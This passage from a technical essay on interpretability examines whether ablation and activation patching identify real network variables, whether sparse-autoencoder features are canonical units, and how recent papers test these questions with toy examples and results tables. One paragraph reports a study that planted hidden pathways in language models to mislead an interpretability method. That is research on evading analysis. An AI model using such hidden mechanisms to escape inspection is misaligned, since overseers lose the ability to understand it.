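| 90° | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Removing the direction 30 degrees from the a-axis changes the first entry to 0.25a − 0.43b, so its sign depends only on b. Removing any direction less than 45 degrees from the a-axis reduces accuracy to chance, so by this measure each one looks like the network's only representation of a.

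Searching for the direction whose removal does the most damage doesn't solve the problem either. If a and b agree on 75% of inputs, then E(ab) = 0.5. When both are needed, removing either variable still increases the error by 1, but removing the 45-degree mixture increases it by 1.5. The search would pick the mixture because the two variables are correlated, even though the next layer must receive them separately.

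### Damage without use

Removing a direction can also change the output when neither of its parts carried any information to it. Suppose h = (2, 0). Nothing reads the first coordinate. The next layer reads the second, but it is 0 on every input. Removing v = (1, 1)/√2 gives

h′ = (2, 0) − √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, −1),

so the output moves from 0 to −1. Removing either coordinate by itself changes nothing.

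For a linear layer and any direction v, the expected squared change in the output after zero ablation is

‖Wv‖² × E(v·h)².

The first factor measures how strongly the next layer responds to v, and the second measures how far activations typically extend along v. In this example they are 0.5 and 2, so their product is 1. The response comes entirely from the second coordinate and the activity entirely from the first, so a large product doesn't show that anything passed from one coordinate to the other.

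Mean ablation would prevent the damage here, because h never changes. But if the first coordinate takes a varying value x with mean 2, setting the component along v to its mean makes the output 1 − x/2, which depends on x even though the network never used it.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a related case in which two coordinates vary and are both read, but always cancel. Suppose the output weights are (1, −1, 0.5, 0.5) and the first two coordinates are equal on every input. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives an output of 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only the second coordinate from the second activation into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), whose output is −1, the same as for the second activation, even though the first two coordinates together never affect the output in an ordinary run.

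### The subspace patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how the same geometry can mislead activation patching. Patching along a direction v copies only the extent along v from another activation h′:

h + (v·h′ − v·h)v.

A toy network turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and applies the output weights (0, 2, 1), so its output is x. The first neuron varies with x but is *causally disconnected*, because its output weight is 0. The second neuron is *dormant*, because it could affect the output but never varies. The third neuron alone seems to carry x to the output.

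The input 1 produces the activation (1, 0, 1). Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from the input 5 changes the activation to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 5. The network behaves as if its input were 5, although the patched direction has no component along the third neuron. Makelov and colleagues prove that such a patch has the largest effect when it mixes the disconnected and dormant directions equally.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Heads in layers 7 and 8 steer the name movers away from the repeated name, mainly by signalling whether that name came first or second. The layer-8 MLP lies between these heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the intended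 effect on the output. They trained one direction on the MLP's neurons and another on the residual stream, then tested both on new names and sentence templates.

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on its output. The team could therefore split the learned direction into a connected and a disconnected part and patch along each. For the residual stream, they counted a part as connected if the three name movers read it. The table gives the average percentage by which each patch reduced the margin between the right name and the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name scores higher on average.

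| What they patched | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |

In the MLP, copying one direction cut the margin almost in half, but copying all the neurons, which includes that direction, slightly increased it. Removing the direction's disconnected part, which can't influence anything by itself, eliminated most of the effect. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect under the same test. Its cosine with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive was 0.78, compared with around 0.03 for random directions.

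When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is the strongest evidence against the view that the MLP had learned to represent name position, because random weights are not a product of training. In the larger GPT-2 XL, they found similar directions that changed a recalled fact, such as the city of the Eiffel Tower. They use this to explain why a popular method of editing facts works even in layers that don't seem to store those facts.

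### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" for what they see as facts about how networks distribute information. They first argue that a genuine direction can fail the test. In the toy network, the third neuron's direction splits into a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching from 5 into 1 with the connected part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the full effect.

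That figure depends on leaving the connected part at its shortened length of 0.45. If we rescale it to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output becomes 5 and the third neuron passes. But the illusory direction also passes, because a network with a single output depends on only one direction, so both connected parts point the same way. The test therefore can't distinguish the third neuron from the illusory direction in the toy network. This matters less for GPT-2's MLP, which has 768 connected dimensions.

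Their argument about axes is stronger. In a rotated basis, the toy network computes x − x + x, and the patched direction carries one of the three copies. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this too. They give a rotation that turns the illusory direction into the one that carries the signal and makes the other two axes disconnected and dormant. The ambiguity is wider still if we remove directions instead of patching them. Removing any one of the following takes the output from x to 0:

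- (0, 0, 1), the third neuron;
- (1, 0, 1)/√2, the direction along which the activation varies;
- (0, 2, 1)/√5, the direction the output reads;
- (1, 1, 0)/√2, the supposed illusion.

The third neuron looks special only because the network's diagram has a circle for it, which is a weak reason to single it out in a purely linear network.

Wu and colleagues also question the experiments on real models. Patching the MLP direction made GPT-2 switch to the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they treat as a failure to find any relevant structure. They note that the margin can fall by half while the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components of a circuit often carry the same signal, and that three such contributions together would change the answer. On factual recall, Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on a single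 pair of facts, so it may only return the answer it was trained to return.

The low switching rate is a reason to doubt that the MLP direction matters much, so it does little to support calling the direction a real variable. For real models, Makelov and colleagues rely on the boundaries between components. The MLP direction would look natural there only if one mixed the MLP's neurons with the residual stream that bypasses them, but attention heads and MLPs seem to do different jobs. The whole-MLP patch is good evidence that GPT-2 doesn't use the direction in ordinary runs, or that whatever the direction contributes is cancelled within the same layer.

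### Larger effects than the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) generalise the comparison with the whole activation in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They prove that if we split an activation into perpendicular parts and patch each one separately, the effects add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole activation. In the toy network the sum is exact. For the change from 1 to 5, the illusory direction contributes +4, its perpendicular partner (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −4, and the third neuron contributes +4, for a total of +4. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction, so an unusually large effect isn't evidence that a method has isolated a variable more cleanly.

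Such excesses are common with DAS. For one sentiment task in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a single learned direction just before the output changed the answer three times as much as replacing the entire input. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that it rewarded matching the effect of replacing the input instead of ever larger effects. Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction also has a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% versus 123.6%). That direction may well be genuine, but some of its measured effect probably comes from its training.

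We know less about how often researchers are misled in practice. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could activate when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. They trained DAS on a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", with the easier-to-detect pathways present. In 81% to 100% of DAS's successes, most of the margin came from those pathways. So DAS readily uses hidden pathways when they exist.

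Liu and Chen found that in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on one grammar task, where they had barred DAS from the directions that carried the genuine signal. Their detector is unreliable when each neuron stays within its own range and only the combination is abnormal, so the low figures don't cover every kind of hidden pathway. They also intervened only on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expected fewer illusions than inside an MLP.

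### Nonlinear functions and optimisers

Real networks aren't purely linear, and a function applied to each neuron separately can privilege the neuron axes. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees clockwise, we get (0, −1.41), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), and rotating back still gives (0, 0). Rotating before ReLU gives a different result from rotating after it, so we can't absorb the rotation into the neighbouring weights as we could in a linear layer.

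*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) introduced an activation function whose preferred axes researchers can rotate to test whether representations follow them. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) reports that representations do tend to follow the axes. This is evidence that the function itself causes some of the alignment, but it doesn't show that each axis holds one feature.

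Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, studies the opposite case, in which the nonlinear function has no preferred axes. An *isotropic* activation function changes the length of a vector but not the line it lies on:

f(h) = σ(‖h‖) h/‖h‖.

For example, if σ reduces a length of 5 to 1, then f turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8). If we first rotate (3, 4) to (5, 0), f gives (1, 0), and rotating back gives (0.6, 0.8) again. For every rotation Q, f(Qh) = Qf(h), so rotating before the nonlinear step gives the same result as rotating after it.

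Bird uses this freedom to rewrite a layer. The singular value decomposition expresses any weight matrix as a rotation or reflection, a separate scaling of each axis, and another rotation or reflection. In an isotropic network, the neighbouring layers can absorb the rotations or reflections. The middle layer then connects each neuron to only one neuron in the next layer, without changing the network's output on any input. One could instead choose axes from the statistics of the activations. Both sets of neurons would describe the same network exactly, so being a neuron can't be what makes something a primitive in an isotropic network.

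The residual stream of an ordinary transformer is close to this situation because components read from it and write to it through linear maps. Its axes should therefore have no special status, but they do. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) measured this with *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of a set of values' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. Features in random directions should give a kurtosis of about 3, the value for a Gaussian distribution. In a model with 200 million parameters, the kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the activations.

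To find the cause, they first replaced the model's normalisation step with one that treats all axes alike, but the effect remained. Rotating the weights of the modified model barely changed its loss, so the finished model didn't depend on its original axes. They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models learned just as well, and their residual streams had a kurtosis close to 3.

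The remaining possible cause is Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales each weight's update separately. Adam's first step divides each entry of the gradient by its own size, so a gradient of (3, 4) gives a step proportional to about (1, 1). In rotated axes where the same gradient is (5, 0), the step is proportional to (1, 0), which points along (0.6, 0.8) in the original axes. The path of training therefore depends on the axes. Elhage and colleagues consider Adam the likely cause but don't claim to have proved it.

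The rotation experiments suggest that a coordinate can stand out because of how the network was trained, even if an equally good network could do without it. Massive activations occupy two fixed dimensions of LLaMA2-7B's residual stream, but this alignment with the axes may not mean that those coordinates are basic units.

### What later layers read

Rotating a layer's basis rotates both the activations and the weights applied to them, so the angle between them stays the same. For example, the cosine of 0.78 between Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction and the direction that most affects the name movers would be the same in any rotated basis. This makes it better evidence than alignment with a coordinate axis, which changes with rotation.

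If a later neuron computes ReLU(w·h), its output depends only on h's component along w, which singles out that direction. But a linear reader that reads a whole plane can't single out one direction within it. Different neurons might also read different directions from the same activation, such as a and a + b.

The quantities a layer uses can differ from those that vary independently in the data. Suppose again that a and b are independent, but the next layer uses only their sum. Removing either the a-axis or the b-axis increases the error by 1, and removing the 45-degree direction between them increases it by 2. Removing the perpendicular direction, which carries a − b, doesn't increase the error. An analyst looking at the inputs would naturally list a and b, even though the next layer uses only a + b.

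### What the data can identify

The activations themselves can also distinguish axes that a removal test can't. In the example with two independent variables, the readings along the 45-degree directions are

p = (a + b)/√2 and q = (a − b)/√2.

The readings p and q are uncorrelated but not independent. Whenever p is 1.41 or −1.41, q is 0, and whenever p is 0, q is 1.41 or −1.41. The two readings are independent only along the original axes, a and b. Kurtosis also distinguishes these axes. For the direction at angle θ it is 1 + sin²2θ, which is lowest, at 1, along a and b and reaches 2 at 45 degrees.

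*Independent component analysis* (ICA), a statistical method for separating mixed signals, generalises the idea. Suppose we observe h = As, where the entries of s are independent sources and A is an unknown invertible matrix. If at most one of the sources is Gaussian, the distribution of h determines the sources up to their order and scale, including sign. We can therefore reorder the sources or replace a source s₁ with −2s₁, but we can't replace two sources with mixtures of them.

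If a and b are Gaussian with equal variance, however, their joint density depends only on a² + b², the squared distance from the centre. The distribution therefore looks the same from every angle, and readings along any two perpendicular axes are independent. No amount of data on the activations could then reveal which axes generated them.

When the variables aren't Gaussian, the choice of direction can also affect how much information removal destroys. If we remove the direction at 30 degrees in the original example, the perpendicular reading is −0.5a + 0.87b. It takes a different value for each of the four combinations of a and b, so a new nonlinear reader could recover both variables perfectly. If we remove the a-axis, no reader can recover a. Both removals gave an expected squared error of 1 with the frozen linear reader, but training a nonlinear reader would distinguish the two directions.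 It wouldn't distinguish every pair. If we remove the direction at 45 degrees, two of the four combinations give the same reading, and the best possible reader still has an expected squared error of 1, the same as when we remove the a-axis.

To guard against the patching illusion, *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces whose activations share little information, rather than subspaces with a large patching effect. In the damage-without-use example, where h = (x, 0), the readings along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 are always equal, so patching one alone creates a combination that no input produces. A method that searches for independent parts would avoid splitting the space along those two directions.

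However, the ICA result requires strong assumptions. A network's features are often correlated, and in superposition they outnumber the dimensions, so A isn't invertible. Even when the assumptions hold, ICA recovers the sources of the activations whether or not later layers use them, so it would find a and b in the network that needs only their sum.

### Telling an axis from a unit

Removing one direction and measuring the change in the output can't distinguish these cases, but doing this for several directions in the same plane often can. The next table gives the expected squared change in the output for the four linear examples, with θ measured from the first coordinate.

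| What the next layer does | Remove 0° | Remove 45° | Remove 90° | Remove −45° | Remove the plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a and b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Needs only a | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Needs only a + b | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Reads the second coordinate of (2, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If researchers tested only the 45-degree direction, the first and last rows would look the same, but testing other directions distinguishes them. In the first row, the performance loss is the same in every direction, which supports a claim about the plane but gives no reason to prefer one axis. In the second and third rows, the loss peaks at the direction the next layer uses, though correlated or unequal variables could shift the peak.

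The last row also peaks at 45 degrees, but removing the whole plane does no damage, because removing the two diagonals changes the output by −1 and +1, which cancel. If removing a direction does more damage than removing a subspace that contains it, that needs an explanation before anyone calls the direction a variable. For a direction found by patching, the corresponding check is to compare it with the whole activation, as Tanyel and Ayvaz do.

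Researchers should then use ordinary inputs to check which later components respond to the direction and whether the part those components read varies without intervention. In the last row, that part doesn't vary. In GPT-2, the name movers read the residual-stream direction, and activations along it clearly separate prompts by which name comes first.

These checks are harder in a real layer, where the subspace may have hundreds of dimensions and later nonlinear steps distort the measured effects of removing directions. Researchers also have to choose the subspace, and a search that leaves out a relevant direction may miss the cancellation. Some features may need the whole plane, so a flat curve doesn't necessarily mean that the search failed to find the right axis.

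## Atomic units: whether a feature can be split and whether the list is unique

A direction that passes all these checks may still be a compound of smaller units. It may also belong to a list of features that would have come out differently with another dictionary size or random seed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units *canonical* if it is

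- unique, so that no other set would do as well;
- complete, so that it leaves out no feature the explanation needs; and
- atomic, so that none of its units breaks down into smaller ones.

Researchers once hoped that neurons or attention heads would be the canonical units of a neural network. Some later conjectured that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a large enough dictionary would find the true features instead.

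### Six latents or nine

One reason to doubt this conjecture is that the sparsity penalty can reward compounds. Leask and colleagues give an example like the earlier one with eggs and cubes, but with three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). Six latents are enough to describe the layer, but a larger SAE might learn nine, one for each combination.

Suppose the six directions are perpendicular and each feature has strength 1 when present. The smaller dictionary reconstructs a blue square perfectly using "blue" and "square", each with a coefficient of 1, for a total of 2. The larger dictionary also reconstructs it perfectly, but uses only the direction (blue + square)/√2, with a coefficient of about 1.41. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine compounds whenever the SAE has enough latents to represent them.

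The saving is the same when colour and shape are independent, so a "blue square" latent doesn't show that the network treats blue squares as special. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) describes a similar tension, in which SAEs that reconstruct activations accurately from few latents often fail to learn latents with a single meaning.

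The list of nine compounds is also harder to extend. If the network learns to represent yellow, that list needs three more latents, while the list of six needs only one.

As dictionaries grow, a broad latent often breaks into narrower ones, a process researchers call *feature splitting*. For example, a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. A narrower latent can be less basic than the one it replaced. When "blue" splits into "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle", each new latent is a compound of "blue" and a shape.

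### Stitching dictionaries together

To find out what larger dictionaries add, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They then moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, which they call *stitching*:

1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find the highest cosine between its direction and any direction in the smaller SAE.
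2. If this is below 0.7, class the latent as *novel* and add it to the smaller SAE.
3. Otherwise, class it as a *reconstruction latent* and link it to every latent in the smaller SAE that it closely resembles.
4. Swap each linked group, taking out the smaller SAE's latents and putting in the larger SAE's.

The swap prevents double counting. If the smaller SAE already reconstructs "blue" with a coefficient of 1, adding a second "blue" latent brings the total to 2 and raises the squared error from 0 to 1.

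Adding novel latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one usually improved the reconstruction. Adding all the novel latents from the SAE with 1,536 latents to the one with 768 reduced the error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have cosine similarities of only about 0.3 to it. On inputs where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete, because it was missing information that the larger one captured. Reconstruction error fell with every increase in size, from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304, so there is no sign that even the largest dictionary was complete.

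Some reconstruction latents closely resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as a compound latent would. A "blue square" latent has a cosine of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square", just enough for the rule to link it to them. But a latent for "large blue square", made equally of three parts, has a cosine of only 0.58 with each, so the rule would class it as novel even though it contains nothing new. The effect on reconstruction error is therefore better evidence of missing information than the number of novel latents. Leask and colleagues repeated the procedure on two SAEs for the model Gemma 2 2B, where a cosine threshold of 0.4 worked better.

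### Decomposing the dictionary itself

Leask and colleagues also looked for compounds directly by training a *meta-SAE*, which rebuilds the directions in another SAE's dictionary instead of a network's activations. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 *meta-latents* and rebuilt each of the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 SAE from about four of them on average. A language model then described each meta-latent from the latents whose directions were rebuilt with it.

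A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents for a rugby latent included sports, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R.

Leask and colleagues checked the decompositions by giving a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asking it to pick the latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options were random latents, though, so a rough match was often enough. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, and replacing them with their nearest equivalents from that SAE made the meta-SAE only slightly worse. This is good evidence that latents in large dictionaries share parts that smaller dictionaries contain as separate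 entries.

It is weaker evidence that those parts are the real units. With 2,304 meta-latents for 49,152 directions, the meta-SAE couldn't give each direction its own entry, so it had to describe most of them as mixtures. It explained only 55.47% of the variance in the directions. Most of the descriptions in the Einstein list would also fit Max Planck, so some of what distinguishes Einstein may be in the unexplained variance. A still smaller meta-SAE could presumably split the meta-latents again. To show that GPT-2 uses the parts separately, someone would have to, for example, change only the "Germany" part and check that the model's answers about Einstein's nationality change while those about his profession don't.

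### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

If an SAE recovered the one true list of features, two runs that differ only in their random starting weights should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Because the order of the latents is arbitrary, they used an algorithm that pairs the latents of two SAEs one to one and maximizes the average similarity of the pairs, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

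Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on an MLP in the small model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unshared latents were easy to interpret. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the latent matched to it in another run responded to fragments of longer words.

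Leask and colleagues had found much closer agreement, with 94% of latents matching between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size. The type of SAE seems to explain much of the difference. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty, which Leask and colleagues used, than between *TopK* SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the largest entries. Agreement was also lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training.

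An SAE can evidently achieve good reconstruction long before its latents settle. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference after 5 million tokens, but only 2% of latents closely matched. That share rose to 29% after 50 million tokens.

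More data may not be enough, however. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data eventually agree, but their proof assumes that training finds the best dictionary and that the best dictionary is unique apart from the order of its entries. Uniqueness can fail in the coloured shapes example. An SAE with seven latents could learn the three colours, the three shapes and one compound of a colour and a shape. If all nine compounds are equally common, the SAE does equally well whichever one it includes, so nine different dictionaries are tied.

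Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at which latents fail to reappear across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, and for each latent in one SAE they calculated what share of the other 95 contained a close match. The average was about 75%, but many latents reappeared in nearly every run while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

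Gerasimov and colleagues found that deleting unstable latents from the reconstruction did much less damage than deleting stable ones, even when they deleted four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower activity. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings more often for unstable latents than for stable ones (38.9% versus 11.3%), while stable latents more often tracked phrases or broader meanings.

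Many unstable latents may reflect the choice of axes discussed in the previous section. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3.

No cosine between the two lists exceeds 0.67, so the runs share no latents at a threshold of 0.7, yet both lists describe the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from different runs occupy similar subspaces, but the effective dimension of these subspaces was around 60% of that of the full space, so they would overlap a good deal by chance. A synthetic test supports the explanation more directly. When the true features lay in a low-dimensional region, SAEs recovered the region but not the individual features.

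This makes stable latents better candidates for real units than unstable ones, but it doesn't show that they are atomic. Every run with room for nine latents might learn the same nine coloured shapes, even though each can be split into a colour and a shape.

### Comparison with random dictionaries

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations and how useful its latents are. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good scores on these measures show that an SAE has found the right units.

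They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, while a TopK SAE recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9%, and one of the other types recovered 3 out of 3,200. So an SAE can sometimes find the true list, but its reconstruction score is a poor guide to whether it did.

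Korznikov and colleagues then tested SAEs on real language models, where nobody knows the true list of features. They compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder stayed fixed at random values. In a third version, the decoder's directions could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

| Test | Fully trained SAEs | Random baselines |
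|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The most relevant score here is causal editing, which measures whether changing some latents alters one attribute in the model's output without changing others. The baselines did as well on it as fully trained SAEs, so a successful intervention on a latent is weak evidence that SAE training has found the network's own unit.

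The latents in the third baseline start as random vectors but still have plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. But at the usual matching threshold of 0.7, each latent would count as the same feature as the random vector it started from. The comparison shows that these scores can't rule out that ordinary SAE latents are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they are.

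### Representational atoms

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, are more optimistic. They give a formal definition of the basic units of a representation and argue that the right kind of SAE can find them. On their definition, a set of directions D consists of *atoms* if every activation m is a combination of at most K of them,

m = Dδ, where δ has at most K non-zero entries,

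and if no two of the directions overlap much. Their measure of overlap is *coherence*, μ, the largest cosine between any two directions, ignoring its sign. They prove that if

μ < 1/(2K − 1),

no activation has two different descriptions that each use K atoms or fewer. The limit is 0.33 for K = 2, about 0.11 for K = 5 and only about 0.01 for K = 50. The earlier dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), which could describe (3, 4) with either two latents or one, has a coherence of 0.8, far above the limit for K = 2.

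The next layer can undo any invertible linear map of the activations, just as it can undo a rotation, but most such maps change the angles between directions. Hu, Cao and colleagues therefore measure overlap after rescaling the space to cancel the effect of such maps.

They score a dictionary on *fidelity* and *stability*. Fidelity is the share of the variance in the activations that the dictionary explains. Stability is the largest fraction q for which the condition holds after we exclude the fraction 1 − q of pairs that overlap most and the fraction 1 − q of activations that use the most atoms. This measures whether directions within one dictionary are separable, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues use "stability" to mean that another training run would find the same directions again.

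Hu, Cao and colleagues found that neurons have high fidelity but low stability. They then compared several types of SAE, including their own design, BiJumpReLU, which keeps an entry if it lies above a learned positive threshold or below a learned negative one. These are average scores on Wikipedia text for Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Fidelity (%) | Stability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 75.5 | 85.6 |
| TopK, 50 active latents | 88.7 | 39.3 |
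| TopK, 20 active latents | 79.6 | 84.9 |
| JumpReLU (positive thresholds only) | 94.9 | 98.4 |
| BiJumpReLU | 97.3 | 99.8 |

BiJumpReLU had the best average on both scores in all eight combinations of model and dataset. The models included two image generators. More stable dictionaries also tended to have latents with more consistent meanings (rank correlation 0.71). These are strong results for a description of activations.

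However, the uniqueness proof requires every pair of directions to stay below the limit, and a stability of 99.8% allows about 0.2% of pairs to exceed it. In a dictionary of 221,000 directions, each direction could exceed the limit with over 400 others.

More seriously, the proof concerns the uniqueness of the coefficients for a given dictionary, and several dictionaries can meet its condition for the same activations. The six colours and shapes have coherence 0 and use two latents at a time, so they are well below the limit of 0.33. The nine compounds also meet the condition. "Blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine of 0.5, but each activation uses only one compound, so the limit is 1. Both dictionaries have perfect fidelity and stability, with or without the rescaling, so the criteria give no basis for choosing between the parts and the compounds.

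Fidelity and stability, like an SAE's training loss, don't depend on what the network does with its activations. The network described earlier that needs both a and b can have the same activations as the one that needs only their sum, so any dictionary gets the same scores in both. A direction can therefore meet the criteria for a "representational atom" without playing any part in the computation.

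Hu, Cao and colleagues also compared their atoms with HowNet, a database that sorts words and phrases into fine-grained categories of meaning. A single atom matched a category almost perfectly in only about 1% of cases. On average, a good match required between 54 and 62 atoms from different layers. The category "district" required 49 in Gemma 2 2B. The team concludes that atoms are finer than human concepts and combine to form them. But an SAE that had split a single "district" feature into dozens of narrow latents could give much the same result.

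### Five criteria for a dictionary

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, start from what people want a dictionary for, which is to explain a model's behaviour in terms they can understand. They argue that its latents should form a basis of *atomic interpretable units*, ideally with one unit for each concept and one concept for each unit. They derive five criteria:

- *Non-redundancy*: no two units stand for the same concept.
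- *Completeness*: every concept has a unit.
- *Monosemanticity*: no unit mixes several concepts.
- *No dead units*: every unit stands for something.
- *Per-input sparsity*: only a few units are active at once, since nobody can use an explanation with a thousand terms.

Meeting them all requires a dictionary with as many units as there are concepts. With fewer, it must leave out or merge some concepts, and with more, some units must be dead or redundant. But that number depends on what counts as a concept. For the coloured shapes, it is six if each colour and each shape is a concept, and nine if each kind of object is. Zhang and Wang accept that researchers have to fix the concepts at a stated level of detail before they can check for monosemanticity.

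Zhang and Wang's main empirical finding is that the dominant latents in the SAEs they tested were systematically less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. A latent's *dominance* is its share of the total activity on an input: if three latents are active with strengths 6, 3 and 1, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. Across these SAEs, which had between 4,000 and 128,000 latents, the ten latents that were active most often accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activity on an input, and for over 30% in some SAEs. Most evaluations give every latent equal weight, so a dictionary can have a good average score even if its most active latents are poor units.

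This seems to conflict with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable latents, which are more active than unstable ones, have clearer descriptions. Both results could be right if a few very dominant latents are hard to interpret but thousands of moderately active ones are not.

Dominance measures a latent's share of the SAE's description, which may differ from the latent's importance to the network. Zhang and Wang say their criteria are necessary but not sufficient for causal use, which also depends on whether later layers use the feature in the context being studied.

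### Atomic at a chosen grain

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) includes causal use in the definition of a single-meaning unit. It identifies five tests that researchers currently use: whether a unit responds to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description in ordinary language, plays a single causal role, or resists splitting into smaller components. A unit can pass one of these tests and fail another. The paper argues that only two conditions define monosemanticity:

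- The unit corresponds to a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation.
- Splitting it further doesn't improve the explanation at the chosen level of grain.

The remaining tests provide inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic, or pick out properties that make it easier for people to understand.

Two networks with the same layer representing coloured shapes show why these conditions are better than the purely representational ones. Suppose one network names the colour and the shape in separate words, while the other looks up a price for each of the nine kinds of object, and the prices follow no pattern. Deleting the "blue square" direction makes both networks fail on blue squares, and fidelity and stability are the same in both.

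But splitting "blue square" improves the explanation of only one of them. In the network that names objects, "blue square" is a compound, because six rules (one for each word) replace nine rules about pairs of words and predict what happens if someone changes blue to red and leaves the shape alone. Any explanation of the network that looks up prices still needs nine separate prices, so splitting "blue square" doesn't simplify it, and "blue square" can be atomic in that network.

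Even in the second network, the answer depends on the question. A neuron could detect blue squares by computing

ReLU(blue + square − 1),

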